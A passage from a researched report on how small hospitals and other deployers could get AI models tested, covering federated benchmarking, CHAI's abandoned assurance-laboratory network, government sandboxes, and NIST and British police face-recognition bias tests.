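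Results from 20 hospitals are hard to compare if each tested the model in its own way. The hospitals could solve this by pooling their patient records in one place, much as employers have combined data in cooperative studies of hiring tests. But *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why hospitals are reluctant to do this: a leak could make them liable, privacy law restricts what they may send, and patients may object. The legal agreements alone often take several months or more.

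In a federated evaluation, the model travels to each hospital's data and only the results leave. MedPerf is an open platform for doing this. With the readmission model, it would work as follows:

1. A committee decides which patients to include, which returns count as readmissions and which measures to calculate.
2. The developer packages the trained model in a container, a bundle of software that runs the same way on different computers. The committee supplies two more containers, one to prepare the data and one to calculate the measures.
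3. Each hospital runs the preparation container on its own records. The container converts them to a common format and checks them for errors. The hospital also has to make sure that its readmissions are labelled correctly.
4. The hospital downloads the model and runs it on the prepared records. The last container compares the predictions with what happened to the patients.
5. Someone at the hospital inspects the file of results and decides whether to upload it.
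6. The platform combines the results, and the committee releases them under rules agreed in advance.

In a 2022 competition for models that outline brain tumours on scans, MedPerf tested 41 models at 32 hospitals on six continents. Users complained of sparse documentation and unhelpful error messages, and the developers have since rewritten the documentation. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), a comparison of such platforms, notes that sites must run the benchmarks themselves and that MedPerf only partly harmonises their data. The 25-bed hospital would therefore need someone who can install the software and fix it when a container fails. A parent health system or a third-party enabler could do this work for many hospitals.

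Federated evaluation offers less privacy for systems that run only on the developer's servers, as many language models do. The container then holds only a link to those servers, so patients' data leave the hospital, and the hospital needs a guarantee that the service complies with privacy law.

### What an average can tell one hospital

The earlier example of thirty credit unions took the average AUROC and the spread between sites as known. Statisticians usually estimate them with a random-effects model. For hospital i, let yᵢ be the measured AUROC and sᵢ its standard error. Let τ (tau) be the standard deviation of the true AUROCs between hospitals. Then:

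wᵢ = 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²)

average = Σ(wᵢ × yᵢ) / Σwᵢ

standard error of the average (SE) = 1 / √Σwᵢ

95% range for a new hospital = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

Each hospital's weight is wᵢ, and t is about 2.1 for 20 hospitals. Analysts estimate τ from how much more the results vary than chance would explain.

Suppose each of the 20 hospitals has 25 beds and a standard error of 0.035. The table compares two groups of hospitals with the same average but different spreads.

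| | Similar hospitals (τ = 0.01) | Varied hospitals (τ = 0.06) |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 95% interval for the average | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| 95% range for a new hospital | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.83 |

Both groups know their average fairly precisely. A hospital outside the first group can expect the model to rank its patients about as well as that average suggests, provided it resembles the members. A hospital outside the second group learns little from the average, because the model could be nearly useless there or very good. Recruiting more members would barely narrow the range of performance a new hospital could expect. With 200 varied hospitals, that range would still be 0.58 to 0.82, although the interval for the average would shrink to 0.69 to 0.71. Outside hospitals need the range most, and they don't get it from a group that publishes only its average.

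The spread also determines how much a member gains from combining its own result with the group's. The 25-bed hospital's margin of about 0.07 either way falls to about 0.02 among the similar hospitals but only to 0.06 among the varied ones.

However, a group of only small hospitals will struggle to measure its spread. Even among the similar hospitals, measured AUROCs would range from about 0.63 to 0.77, almost entirely by chance. With 20 such results, the true τ could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.04. A few large members would help, because chance affects their results much less.

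Large members can also dominate the combined result. In the Tennessee study, the academic centre supplied so many of the cases that the combined result was almost identical to the centre's own. The random-effects formula largely prevents this. If analysts assumed no differences between hospitals, a large hospital with a standard error of 0.005 would get 49 times the weight of the 25-bed hospital. With a τ of 0.04, it gets only 1.7 times the weight. The average then describes a typical hospital rather than a typical patient, which is what a small hospital needs when deciding whether to buy the model.

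### Why hospitals may hold back

Differing definitions can make a model's performance look more variable than it is. If half the hospitals count only returns to the same hospital and half also count returns elsewhere, some of the variation in results comes from that difference. A shared container can apply one rule everywhere, but it can't find the 24 returns to the regional hospital that are missing from the 25-bed hospital's own records. The hospitals would have to get those records from each other or from an insurer, or agree to count only returns to the same hospital and miss the others.

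Results can reveal something about patients even when no records leave the hospital. If a tiny hospital reports that a model missed three of five returning patients who spoke little English, people in the town may guess who they are. The group can withhold figures for fewer than, say, ten patients, but it would then lose the subgroup results that small hospitals can't produce alone, unless it adds up several hospitals' numbers before anyone sees them.

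Developers take a risk too, because each hospital receives a copy of the model. MedPerf's standard terms are meant to ban reverse engineering and spare the parties from negotiating a new agreement each time. In 2023, technical protection for the models was still in development. Each hospital's own contract with the developer must also allow the test and the release of the results.

The radiology college limits free-riding by giving its reports only to sites that enrol and by requiring enrolment for ARCH-AI recognition. Coombs and colleagues describe the recognition as a way to build trust with patients and insurers, so a hospital that contributes gets a benefit that others can't copy. The disadvantage is that practices outside the registry don't get the comparisons. The GovAI Coalition instead publishes its templates for anyone to use. That works for documents that volunteers can write once,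 but would be harder to sustain for tests that members must repeat every year.

### Has sharing led small organisations to test more?

Nobody has yet shown that joining a consortium leads small deployers to test more of their AI. The Health AI Partnership's pilot is the most likely to provide evidence, because an independent team is evaluating it, but it had no findings when Gulamali and colleagues published their account in October 2025. The radiology registry and the GovAI Coalition have published membership figures, but these don't show how much testing members would have done without joining. Fierce Healthcare reports that the Coalition for Health AI has announced plans to validate models for community health centres.

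Gulamali and colleagues base their case for public funding on an earlier programme. From 2010, the US government paid regional extension centres to help small and rural practices choose and install electronic health records. By 2014, 89% of participating practices had adopted at least part of such a system, compared with 58% of non-participating practices. This difference probably overstates the centres' effect, since practices that wanted electronic records had more reason to sign up. Checking whether a practice has installed a record system is also much easier than checking whether it has tested a model properly. Gulamali and colleagues accept part of this point, and want future programmes to measure safe and effective use of AI rather than adoption alone.

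They also argue that support has to come before regulation, because if the law required local validation first, hospitals without the means to do it would be unable to use AI at all. This is a strong objection to a rule without funding, but a government could introduce the rule and the funding together, as one did when it offered payments for adopting electronic records and funded the extension centres.

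Shared testing might be funded on a similar scale to the government's telehealth centres of excellence, which received $16.25 million over five years, or $3.25 million a year. At $100 an hour, that would pay for about 18 full-time analysts. If they served the country's 1,500 community health centres but none of its small hospitals, each analyst would cover more than 80 health centres.

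## What became of the plan for a national network of health AI assurance laboratories?

Hospitals that share protocols or results still have to do part of each test themselves. They could hand over much more of the work to an assurance laboratory, an independent body that tests AI systems against agreed standards and reports the results. In 2024 the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include large US health systems and technology companies, set out to create a national network of about 30 such laboratories, but the network never opened.

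### What the laboratories were meant to do

Shah, Halamka, Saria and colleagues (2024) first proposed the plan in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, an article in the medical journal JAMA. They argued that the US had plenty of guidance on evaluating health AI but no public, nationwide way of applying it. Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a summary of the article, mentions more than 200 recommendations on how to report a model's performance or describe its data. Studies also used such different criteria that buyers could hardly compare products.

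Halamka and Cerrato (2024), in *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?*, list five tasks for the network. For the 25-bed hospital's readmission model, a laboratory would measure accuracy and bias, repeat the measurements for subgroups of patients, and study whether clinicians could use the model. It would also simulate what happens when staff time is short, for instance if the model flags four patients a week and the nurse can phone only two. The laboratory would monitor the model after the hospital started using it. A national registry open to the public would hold the results.

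The JAMA article also considered other arrangements, including government laboratories, commercial laboratories and a laboratory at each hospital. Halamka and Cerrato point out that having a laboratory at each hospital would put small hospitals at a disadvantage, and they see ethical problems in laboratories run by large AI developers. The article recommended starting with a few laboratories that would try different approaches.

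### Thirty laboratories in a year

CHAI was much more ambitious. Shah, Halamka and Saria sat on its board, and its first chief executive was Brian Anderson, a former family doctor who had helped found the coalition in 2021. In March 2024, the month CHAI relaunched as a nonprofit, Anderson said about 30 laboratories would open that year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. He compared them to the organisations that test electrical goods and cars, and promised to publish a report card on every model "in a registry for everyone to see".

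CHAI had little money for the laboratories. Its founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million, according to an agreement that Fierce Healthcare obtained. Even if all of it had gone to the 30 laboratories, each would have received about $42,000, enough for roughly 420 hours of work at $100 an hour. The laboratories therefore needed paying customers or hosts willing to subsidise them.

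CHAI's role was to certify the laboratories. In October 2024 it published draft rules based on ISO 17025, the main international standard for testing laboratories (CHAI, 2024). A laboratory would have to disclose conflicts of interest with developers and protect patient data and developers' intellectual property. Meeting such a standard can show that a laboratory measures competently, but not that it uses the outcome definition that matters to hospitals. The outcome definition was the problem with Epic's figures for its first sepsis model.

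The Biden administration supported the idea. Two officials from the US health department, HHS, joined CHAI's board as nonvoting members. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, saw private testing as a way around his agency's shortage of staff. In September 2024 HHS's deputy secretary announced that the government itself would launch a national network of laboratories. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare at the time that CHAI did not know what the announcement meant.

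### Who would pay?

About 80 people from CHAI's member organisations met in Las Vegas in October 2024 to discuss the laboratories. CHAI had already promised to announce the first two by the end of the year, but Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs* shows that members had not yet agreed on who the customers were.

In the easiest case, a developer wanted a test before applying to the FDA, and participants agreed that the developer should pay. But many models never go through FDA review, and some of the most productive developers are health systems that build models for their own patients. It was unclear whether these health systems would want to use an outside laboratory.

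Opinions differed more on who should pay when a hospital wants to test a product before buying it. A doctor from a large academic centre thought the hospital should, because hospitals already pay for their own testing. Others expected that a developer who paid would want a favourable result in return, and would add the cost to its prices anyway. Another suggestion was to split the bill and increase the developer's share over time.

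A laboratory that employed five people full-time at $100 an hour would spend about $1 million a year on them. If it charged $50,000 per test, it would have to sell 20 tests a year to break even, and 30 such laboratories would have to sell 600. CHAI had suggested that each laboratory might hold data from its own part of the country. A developer that wanted results from all 30 would then have to pay $1.5 million to test a single model.

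Specialisation would make it harder for a laboratory to find enough customers. One that specialised in a single kind of imaging model might have too little work to survive. But a laboratory that accepted every kind of product might not test any of them well, because health AI is so varied. One participant compared the variety to the differences between a microwave, a boat and an airplane.

Participants wanted rural hospitals to have access but had not agreed on how to provide it. A public registry would help, though nobody knew whether CHAI would charge for it. One person suggested that ten wealthy health systems could test products first and publish the results for everyone else. Others noted that the results might not apply to rural patients if those systems' data did not include them.

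### Objections from start-ups and Congress

Start-ups and their investors objected early. Julie Yoo, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Ruth Reader (2024) of Politico that several of the likely testers ran their own AI incubators, whose products could compete with the ones they reviewed. Punit Soni, who runs the note-writing company Suki AI, warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Both had a financial interest in easy market access, but the conflict they described was real, because Halamka, who chaired CHAI's board, expected major universities to host the laboratories, and the universities were developing AI themselves.

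Anderson replied that start-ups could join CHAI and help set the standards, and Halamka promised sliding-scale membership fees. Under CHAI's disclosure rules, buyers would have learned of a conflict of interest, but the conflict would have remained. The rules CHAI announced included nothing like Gujarat's random assignment of auditors.

Shamim Nemati of the University of California San Diego objected on scientific grounds, preferring government-regulated clinical trials at many sites and arguing that developers need to fine-tune a model everywhere hospitals use it. Anderson answered that tests on old records would cost less than trials, and that CHAI would give its members tools for local tuning and monitoring. Such tests are cheaper, but they can't show whether the nurse's calls prevent readmissions.

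Republicans in Congress took up the complaint about competition. At a hearing in May 2024, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks said the arrangement "does not pass the smell test". The two HHS officials left CHAI's board in July. One had taken on new duties at HHS, and the FDA said it no longer needed to be involved at that level. Fox's *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* describes a letter from late that year in which four House Republicans asked HHS to withdraw its support. They objected in particular to fee-charging laboratories made up of companies that competed with each other.

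### How BeeKeeperAI tests a model

CHAI certified its first testing arrangement in May 2025. Under it, the software company BeeKeeperAI and two medical schools, the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta, offered to test models for chronic heart failure.

The arrangement solves a problem of trust. The medical schools can't hand patient records to a developer, and the developer doesn't want to hand over its model. Testing works as follows:

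1. The developer specifies the data its model needs, such as laboratory results or heart scans.
2. Each medical school selects matching records from a larger dataset it has already prepared, and confirms that they meet the requirements. The records carry no identifying details.
3. BeeKeeperAI's platform, EscrowAI, runs the model on the records in a secure computing environment. According to CHAI, BeeKeeperAI never takes possession of the data or the model.
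4. The developer decides whether to publish the results in CHAI's registry.

The price depends on how complex the model is, how much data it needs and how long it needs access. In *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*, BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, Michael Blum, told Fierce Healthcare that a simple test could take a week or two and would not be particularly expensive, but he gave no figures. He hoped to support dozens of other uses within three to six months.

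At launch, however, no model was being tested or waiting for a test. Blum said that many start-ups had nothing ready, and that another validation "could create waves" for those already selling a product. A developer with paying customers has little to gain from a test that might make its product look bad. Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* reported that CHAI had certified two laboratories by October 2025.

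In the fourth step, CHAI retreated from its original promise. Anderson had said in March 2024 that everyone would see the report cards, and CHAI repeated in October that the results would be public. By May 2025, developers could keep bad results private. Healthcare Innovation's *Morehouse, Mount Sinai Turn to Collaboration Platform for Rapid AI Development* (2025) reports that Mount Sinai's medical school was also an investor in BeeKeeperAI. The school therefore stood to gain if more developers bought tests.

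For the 25-bed hospital, the main limitation was the data. It came from two urban medical schools, though Fierce Healthcare described the dataset as nationally representative. Morehouse's patients were diverse in race and income, so testing on their data could reveal failures that a narrower dataset would hide, but it could not show how the model would perform at a small hospital with one nurse and incomplete lists of patients' chronic conditions.

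In principle, the same software could run a model on the small hospital's own records. But the hospital would first have to select the patients, prepare and document the records, and confirm their quality, which is the medical schools' part of the work. These tasks are much of what makes a local evaluation expensive, and the hospital would still have too few cases.

### Two accounts of the change

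CHAI had changed direction by the time BeeKeeperAI's service opened. Anderson later told Fierce Healthcare that the laboratory plan collapsed near the start of President Trump's second term, in early 2025. CHAI did not announce the change until June, when it introduced "assurance resource providers". Most of these were companies whose software helps hospitals keep track of the AI they already use.

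Anderson says CHAI misjudged what its members wanted. It had expected doctors and nurses to care most about testing before purchase, but they cared more about monitoring after installation. A conversation with the wealthy hospital that was spending millions a year on AI governance helped change Anderson's mind. Anderson now calls the laboratory plan a mistake and says an organisation like CHAI has to drop ideas that don't work. Mara Lederman, co-founder of the partner company Signal1, similarly suggested thinking of CHAI as a start-up.

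Critics objected to both the result of the change and how CHAI made it. An executive who had worked closely with CHAI told Fierce Healthcare anonymously that it had gathered one of the largest coalitions in the field but had "thus far failed to deliver". The executive thought CHAI had rushed to promise specific products before its members agreed on a goal. In June 2025 Anderson told members that "the assurance labs are not dead" and told Fierce Healthcare that the change was one of "naming conventions". These statements are hard to reconcile with the later account that the plan had collapsed months earlier.

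The change was substantive, because an assurance laboratory gives buyers an outside judgement of a product, whereas governance software helps a hospital organise its own checks. Fierce Healthcare could not establish whether the 32 organisations that had wanted to run laboratories learned that the plan was over. Anderson said many of them had become resource providers, but two of the companies he might have meant said they joined CHAI only in spring 2025.

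### October 2025

CHAI's relations with the Trump administration broke down after CHAI dropped its plan for the laboratories. In *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, published in the Washington Examiner, Jim O'Neill, deputy secretary of HHS, and Marty Makary, head of the FDA, accused the previous administration of giving CHAI and its "Big Tech backers" the power to regulate start-ups. They wrote that HHS would not "force taxpayers to fund assurance labs". The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., called CHAI a "cartel".

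CHAI had no legal power to stop hospitals from buying untested products or developers from selling them. It described its laboratories as outside any government regulatory process, and O'Neill himself told Politico that the group had no regulatory authority. But O'Neill and Makary had some reason to worry about what might follow. An HHS plan published in January 2025, days before Trump took office, cited the JAMA proposal and said the department might consider new rules to encourage private testing. If hospitals had then insisted on a report from a CHAI-certified laboratory, start-ups would have had to pay for one, possibly from a competitor.

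Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI after the article appeared. Anderson said that no health care providers left and that the criticism came as a surprise after several meetings with the administration.

### What came afterwards

The programmes that followed mostly check or improve how organisations manage AI. Only a few of them test products, and none offers small hospitals a routine test on their own patients.

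| Programme | Tests a product | Checks an organisation's procedures | Tests local performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeeKeeperAI, Mount Sinai and Morehouse | Yes, on the medical schools' data | No | No |
| CHAI partner programme | Some partners do | No, but partners sell help with them | Possible with some partners' software |
| Joint Commission guidance and CHAI playbooks | No | No, they give advice | No |
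| Joint Commission certification | No | Yes | No |
| URAC certification | No | Yes | No |
| American Heart Association laboratory | Yes, heart models | No | Not at each hospital |

CHAI's partner programme replaced the resource providers in early 2026. In February CHAI asked the companies to stop calling themselves CHAI-certified. The programme now directs members to suppliers of data, governance software, services and testing, according to a partner's announcement on Business Wire. Some of this software could help a hospital track how a model performs on its own patients. But Lederman describes Signal1's customers as health systems going from 50 AI tools to 100 and then 300, while the 25-bed hospital is considering one tool.

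The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and CHAI published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. The Joint Commission's voluntary certification followed in June 2026 and is open to any health care organisation, including those it doesn't accredit. According to the law firm Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care*, the certification covers how an organisation governs its AI rather than the individual products it uses. A hospital could therefore have a good process for approving and monitoring models and still use one that performs badly on its patients, particularly if it has too few cases to notice.

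Certification might still lead to more testing. Baker Donelson suggests that certification could serve as evidence of responsible practice in a lawsuit, which gives a hospital a reason to write down who checks each model and when. The firm also tells its clients to keep validating models locally, whether or not the FDA has cleared them.

The playbooks that CHAI released in May 2026 turn the guidance into practical steps, with basic controls that depend on an organisation's size. More than 150 people from over 100 health care organisations helped write them, and HIT Consultant reports that CHAI wanted them to work for organisations with small budgets. They may save a small hospital from inventing its own procedures, but it is less certain that many small hospitals will read them. Two months before the release, CHAI (2026) reported that its working groups had more than 1,000 active members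 but that their publications had been downloaded only about 220 times in 2026.

In July CHAI started PULSE, a similar project for public health agencies. The agencies will try generative AI for tasks such as translation and predicting waves of drug use, and the consulting firm Accenture will help turn their experience into more playbooks. OpenAI and Anthropic donated licences for up to 2,000 users, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026). The donations make the trials cheaper, but the agencies will be judging tools that the developers chose to supply.

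URAC, another accrediting organisation, announced an AI certification programme in the second half of 2025. It assesses whether the AI practices of health care providers and developers meet technical and ethical standards. Like the Joint Commission's certification, it doesn't measure how well a model works.

The American Heart Association, a medical charity, has come closest to the original idea. It is working with the health data company Dandelion Health on a laboratory for models that predict heart disease and related conditions. Fierce Healthcare's *HLTH25* reports that Dandelion will review models both before and after FDA clearance. Because the laboratory covers one group of diseases, it avoids having to test very different kinds of products and can reuse its data and outcome definitions. It may help a small hospital reject a poor heart model, but the hospital would still have to check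 the product on its own patients. It would also get no help with a general readmission model or a note-writing tool.

### Politics, demand or design?

If Anderson's dates are right, CHAI gave up the laboratories in early 2025, before O'Neill and Makary published their attack in October, so politics did not cause the original collapse. The change of administration did remove two possible sources of income. The government could have paid for tests or required them, as the January 2025 plan hinted, but the new HHS leadership refused to pay for them and showed no interest in requiring them.

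Without public support, the laboratories depended on customers who had little reason to pay. Their results could still have been useful to hospitals. David Newman, a senior doctor at Sanford Health, told Axios for *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) that he had received 22 emails from AI companies and had no way of knowing whether anyone had validated their products. Sanford runs 48 medical centres and tests AI with its own analysts, but Newman doubted that smaller systems could sustain this. Anderson also seems to think that evidence is still missing. In December 2026, Hughes reported in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (2026) Anderson's view that a lack of proof that the tools work is a bigger obstacle than policy.

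Anderson's finding that members preferred monitoring may therefore largely reflect which members CHAI asked. A wealthy hospital that can already test models before buying them will worry more about the cost of monitoring dozens of them afterwards. Small hospitals need help with monitoring too, but those without an analyst gain little from software that needs staff to act on its results.

The design had problems that neither money nor political support would have solved. Thirty laboratories could have produced useful evidence if they had all tested the same model and published every result. Suppose the average AUROC was 0.75 and the true values varied between sites with a standard deviation of 0.03. If each laboratory had enough cases to measure its own AUROC precisely, the random-effects formula would predict an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.81 at a new, similar hospital. With only two sites,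 as at BeeKeeperAI, the same formula gives a range from worse than chance to perfect, because two results provide almost no information about how much sites vary.

Even with the full network, the 25-bed hospital would have had to check its own calibration, its records and its nurse's workload. CHAI accepted this in October 2024, when it wrote in *Building Trust in Health AI* that the laboratories would "complement local validation and monitoring". In the same article, CHAI offered the laboratories to rural clinics that lacked the expertise to validate models locally.

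## Can governments and regulators provide the tests?

A government can fund tests from taxes, so it doesn't need paying customers as CHAI's laboratories do. Some governments pay for data and facilities that developers can use for testing. Others run sandboxes, in which a developer tries out a product with a regulator's help. In face recognition, the US and British governments have run or commissioned the tests themselves. Most of these schemes are meant to help developers get products to market, and few produce results that a small deployer can use.

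### Test facilities in Europe and India

The EU funds Testing and Experimentation Facilities for farming and food, health care, manufacturing and cities, according to LNE, France's national testing laboratory. The health network, TEF-Health, has a budget of €60 million and 52 partners, including hospitals and universities. Health Data Hub's *TEF-Health* describes it as a five-year project that began in January 2023, so its current funding should last until about the end of 2027.

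Small companies get a discount or pay nothing, while larger ones pay a set rate. In early 2026 Health Data Hub, France's national platform for health data, offered its part of the service for free. A company could qualify only if it had received no more than €300,000 in state aid over three years and its product was past the early laboratory stage. Participating companies received no cash and had to supply their own staff for the project.

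TEF-Health's brochure *Unlocking Health* (2026) describes the network's aim as helping small and medium-sized companies turn AI and robotics into "market-ready offerings". The developer of a readmission model could use the network to test the model on hospital data and prepare for the CE mark, which many products need before they can be sold in the EU. A small hospital would benefit if the developer then published the results and the test patients resembled its own. But the network's customers are companies with something to sell, which excludes a hospital that only wants to check a product it has bought.

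India's platform puts more emphasis on whose data the test uses. The National Health Authority, which runs the country's public health insurance scheme, and the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur launched BODH (Benchmarking Open Data Platform for Health AI) in early 2026. Rediff's *How India Is Leading The Way In Health AI Benchmarking* (2026) reports that BODH will test models on varied Indian datasets before they are used nationally. This could expose failures like those of the English COVID-19 models in Vietnam.

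BODH uses a federated design, in which developers can train a model on a site's data but take away only the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, according to Millennium Post's *Health Minister JP Nadda launches BODH AI at India AI Impact Summit*. The original agreement promised performance benchmarks that anyone could verify, Ang reported in *India to harness ABDM data to develop public AI*. A hackathon on the underlying platform drew 374 registrations in January 2026, IIT Kanpur reports, but in May officials still described BODH as under development. No test results appear to be public yet. Clinics that keep paper records will probably be missing from BODH's data, so even a national test could be a poor measure of how a model performs there.

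### What happens in a sandbox

The EU's AI Act requires each member state to set up a sandbox or join another country's, originally by August 2026. Small companies get priority and pay nothing, apart from exceptional costs. The developer normally applies and can bring a deployer as a partner. At the end, the authority writes a report that the developer can use as evidence that it follows the law. A small hospital could therefore take part if a developer invited it, but it can't ask a sandbox to check a product.

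AI sandboxes are becoming common. IAPP's *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives* cites a February 2025 count of 23 countries planning them.

Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has run a sandbox for medical AI, called the AI Airlock, since April 2024. The pilot produced four case studies. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) reports 51 applications to the second round, 76% of them from very small or small companies. The regulator accepted seven products. The government is now providing £1.2 million a year until 2029, according to Pharmafile's *MHRA expands its pioneering AI Airlock programme with £3.6m funding boost* (2026). If the Airlock again takes seven products a year, it will spend about £170,000 on each.

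For that money, the regulator learns how its rules apply to AI. Four of the seven products went only through workshops, where experts discussed hypothetical situations. The other three were also tested on data, and some of those tests resembled a silent trial.

One of those three was a note-writing tool from the company Tortus. The team tested two safeguards, first offline and then on real notes. A filter that removes invented content worked in both settings. The second safeguard, which blocks attempts to manipulate the system, greatly reduced content outside the product's stated purpose offline. It had no significant effect on real notes because real users weren't trying to manipulate the tool. About 39% of real notes showed signs of such out-of-scope content without the safeguards, compared with 20% with them. Most of that improvement presumably came from the filter.

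These results would interest any clinic considering such a tool, but they don't show how many allergies the tool would leave out of that clinic's notes. An outside evaluation found that participants valued the Airlock and wanted it to produce clearer guidance. Technical experts also said that testing, which had lasted about five months, should last six to twelve.

Singapore's scheme is open to deployers as well as developers. The government's media and technology authority, IMDA, and the AI Verify Foundation match organisations that use generative AI with specialist testing companies. They began with a pilot in February 2025, which paired 17 deployers with 16 testers, and made it a permanent sandbox that July. The foundation reports that by May 2026 the scheme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, apparently the pilot's 17 and a later group of 13.

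A test in the Global AI Assurance Sandbox examines the deployer's whole application, including the documents and software connected to the language model, so it is much closer to a local evaluation than an outside laboratory's test is. In one case, Changi General Hospital and the company Guardrails AI tested a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about clinical guidelines. A test can last up to three months, according to the OECD's entry for the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

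AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* sets conditions that would exclude many small deployers. An application must add something new to the organisers' knowledge. The first clinic to test a note-writing tool might qualify, but the twentieth clinic with the same tool probably would not, even though its patients and doctors are different. The organisers charge nothing for advice and introductions, but the testing company may charge. The organisers have been working on a partial subsidy, with preference for tests done in Singapore.

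Participants also don't have to publish their results, only their methods, so other clinics can copy a test without learning whether the product works. Deployers must contribute expertise too. According to the Singapore Economic Development Board, the pilot showed that experts were essential at every stage, from designing the test to interpreting the results. In May 2026 Singapore announced a programme to accredit testing companies, which should make it easier to choose one but won't cover the cost of hiring it.

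### Face recognition: a free test for every developer

The US government has tested face recognition software since the 1990s. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now runs the tests continuously, and developers from any country can enter for free. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* sets out the procedure for one of them. A developer signs an agreement, adapts its software so that NIST's programs can run it, checks it with NIST's validation package and sends an encrypted copy. NIST then runs the software on its own images and publishes the results.

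This avoids several of CHAI's problems. NIST doesn't depend on developers' fees, so it has no reason to please them. It tests every product on the same images, so buyers can compare products. According to NIST, developers can enter the main tests only once every four months, which limits their chances to tune their software to those images.

NIST also has far more data than any deployer could collect. In 2019 it tested nearly 200 algorithms for differences between demographic groups, using more than 18 million images of over 8 million people. A small police force can read the results without paying or hiring an analyst. Biometric Update reports that a NIST evaluation is expected or required for many public and private contracts, which gives developers a strong reason to take part.

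### What the British police test added

A NIST ranking shows how well an algorithm can perform, but a police force also needs to know how its own version performs with its chosen settings. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, commissioned such a test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute. The tested system searches about 19 million police custody photographs, and forces use it around 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

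An officer submits an image of an unknown person, for example from a security camera, and the software returns the most similar custody photographs. Each has a similarity score, and the software can leave out any below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more of the people the police are looking for.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test, in which the laboratory searched for photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and police cadets, among about 180,000 real custody images. The volunteer's photograph was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for another 3,914, in which any match was false.

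With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. A ranking based on this measure would make the system look almost perfect for everyone. The differences between groups appeared when the laboratory applied thresholds:

| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, white people | False matches, Asian people | False matches, Black people | False matches, Black women |
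|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The false-match columns give the share of searches that returned a match even though the person searched for was not in the database. At a threshold of 0.80, this happened about 100 times as often for Black women as for white women. The person in the wrongly matched custody photograph, who is usually of the same ethnicity and sex as the person searched for, might then become a suspect.

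The police were also using an old version of the software, which its developer, Cognitec, released in 2020 and has updated several times since. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that NIST had recorded improvements in the later versions. A buyer who looked up Cognitec's latest NIST results would have seen results for a newer version than the one the police were using.

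The British test also had limits. Its photographs were mostly sharp and well posed, unlike many images from security cameras. The real database is about 100 times larger than the one in the test, which gives the software many more chances to find a false match. The group of Black women contained only 60 people, so their false-match rate at 0.80 could plausibly be from 5% to 15%. If a national laboratory with 401 volunteers gets a range this wide, a single police force has little hope of measuring such differences alone.

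The mix of people the police search for also affects who is falsely matched. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top false matches and white men 4%. When the laboratory adjusted the searches to match the mix of people arrested, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%. A force would need its own search records to work out who bears the risk in its area.

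### What the police did with the result

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

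At 25,000 searches a month, that fall means about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. Nobody has published how many of those matches were correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches. The much larger drop in practice could mean that most of the police's matches had been false, that blurry images score poorly even when the match is right, or that many of the people were not in the database. To find out, the police would have to follow up a random sample of real searches.

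The Home Office and the council refused to say which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office says the current setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups were large.

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm and planned to start operational tests in early 2026. It says police can use the algorithm at settings with no significant differences between groups. In November 2026, police inspectors still found that the system was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article.

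One commissioned test informed all 43 police forces in England and Wales about a system they share, including small forces that could never have paid for the test themselves. The laboratory saved much of the work by reusing photographs that London's police had collected in 2022 for a test of a different algorithm. If somebody commissioned a similar test of a widely used readmission model, it could serve hundreds of small hospitals.

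### Who can use these schemes?

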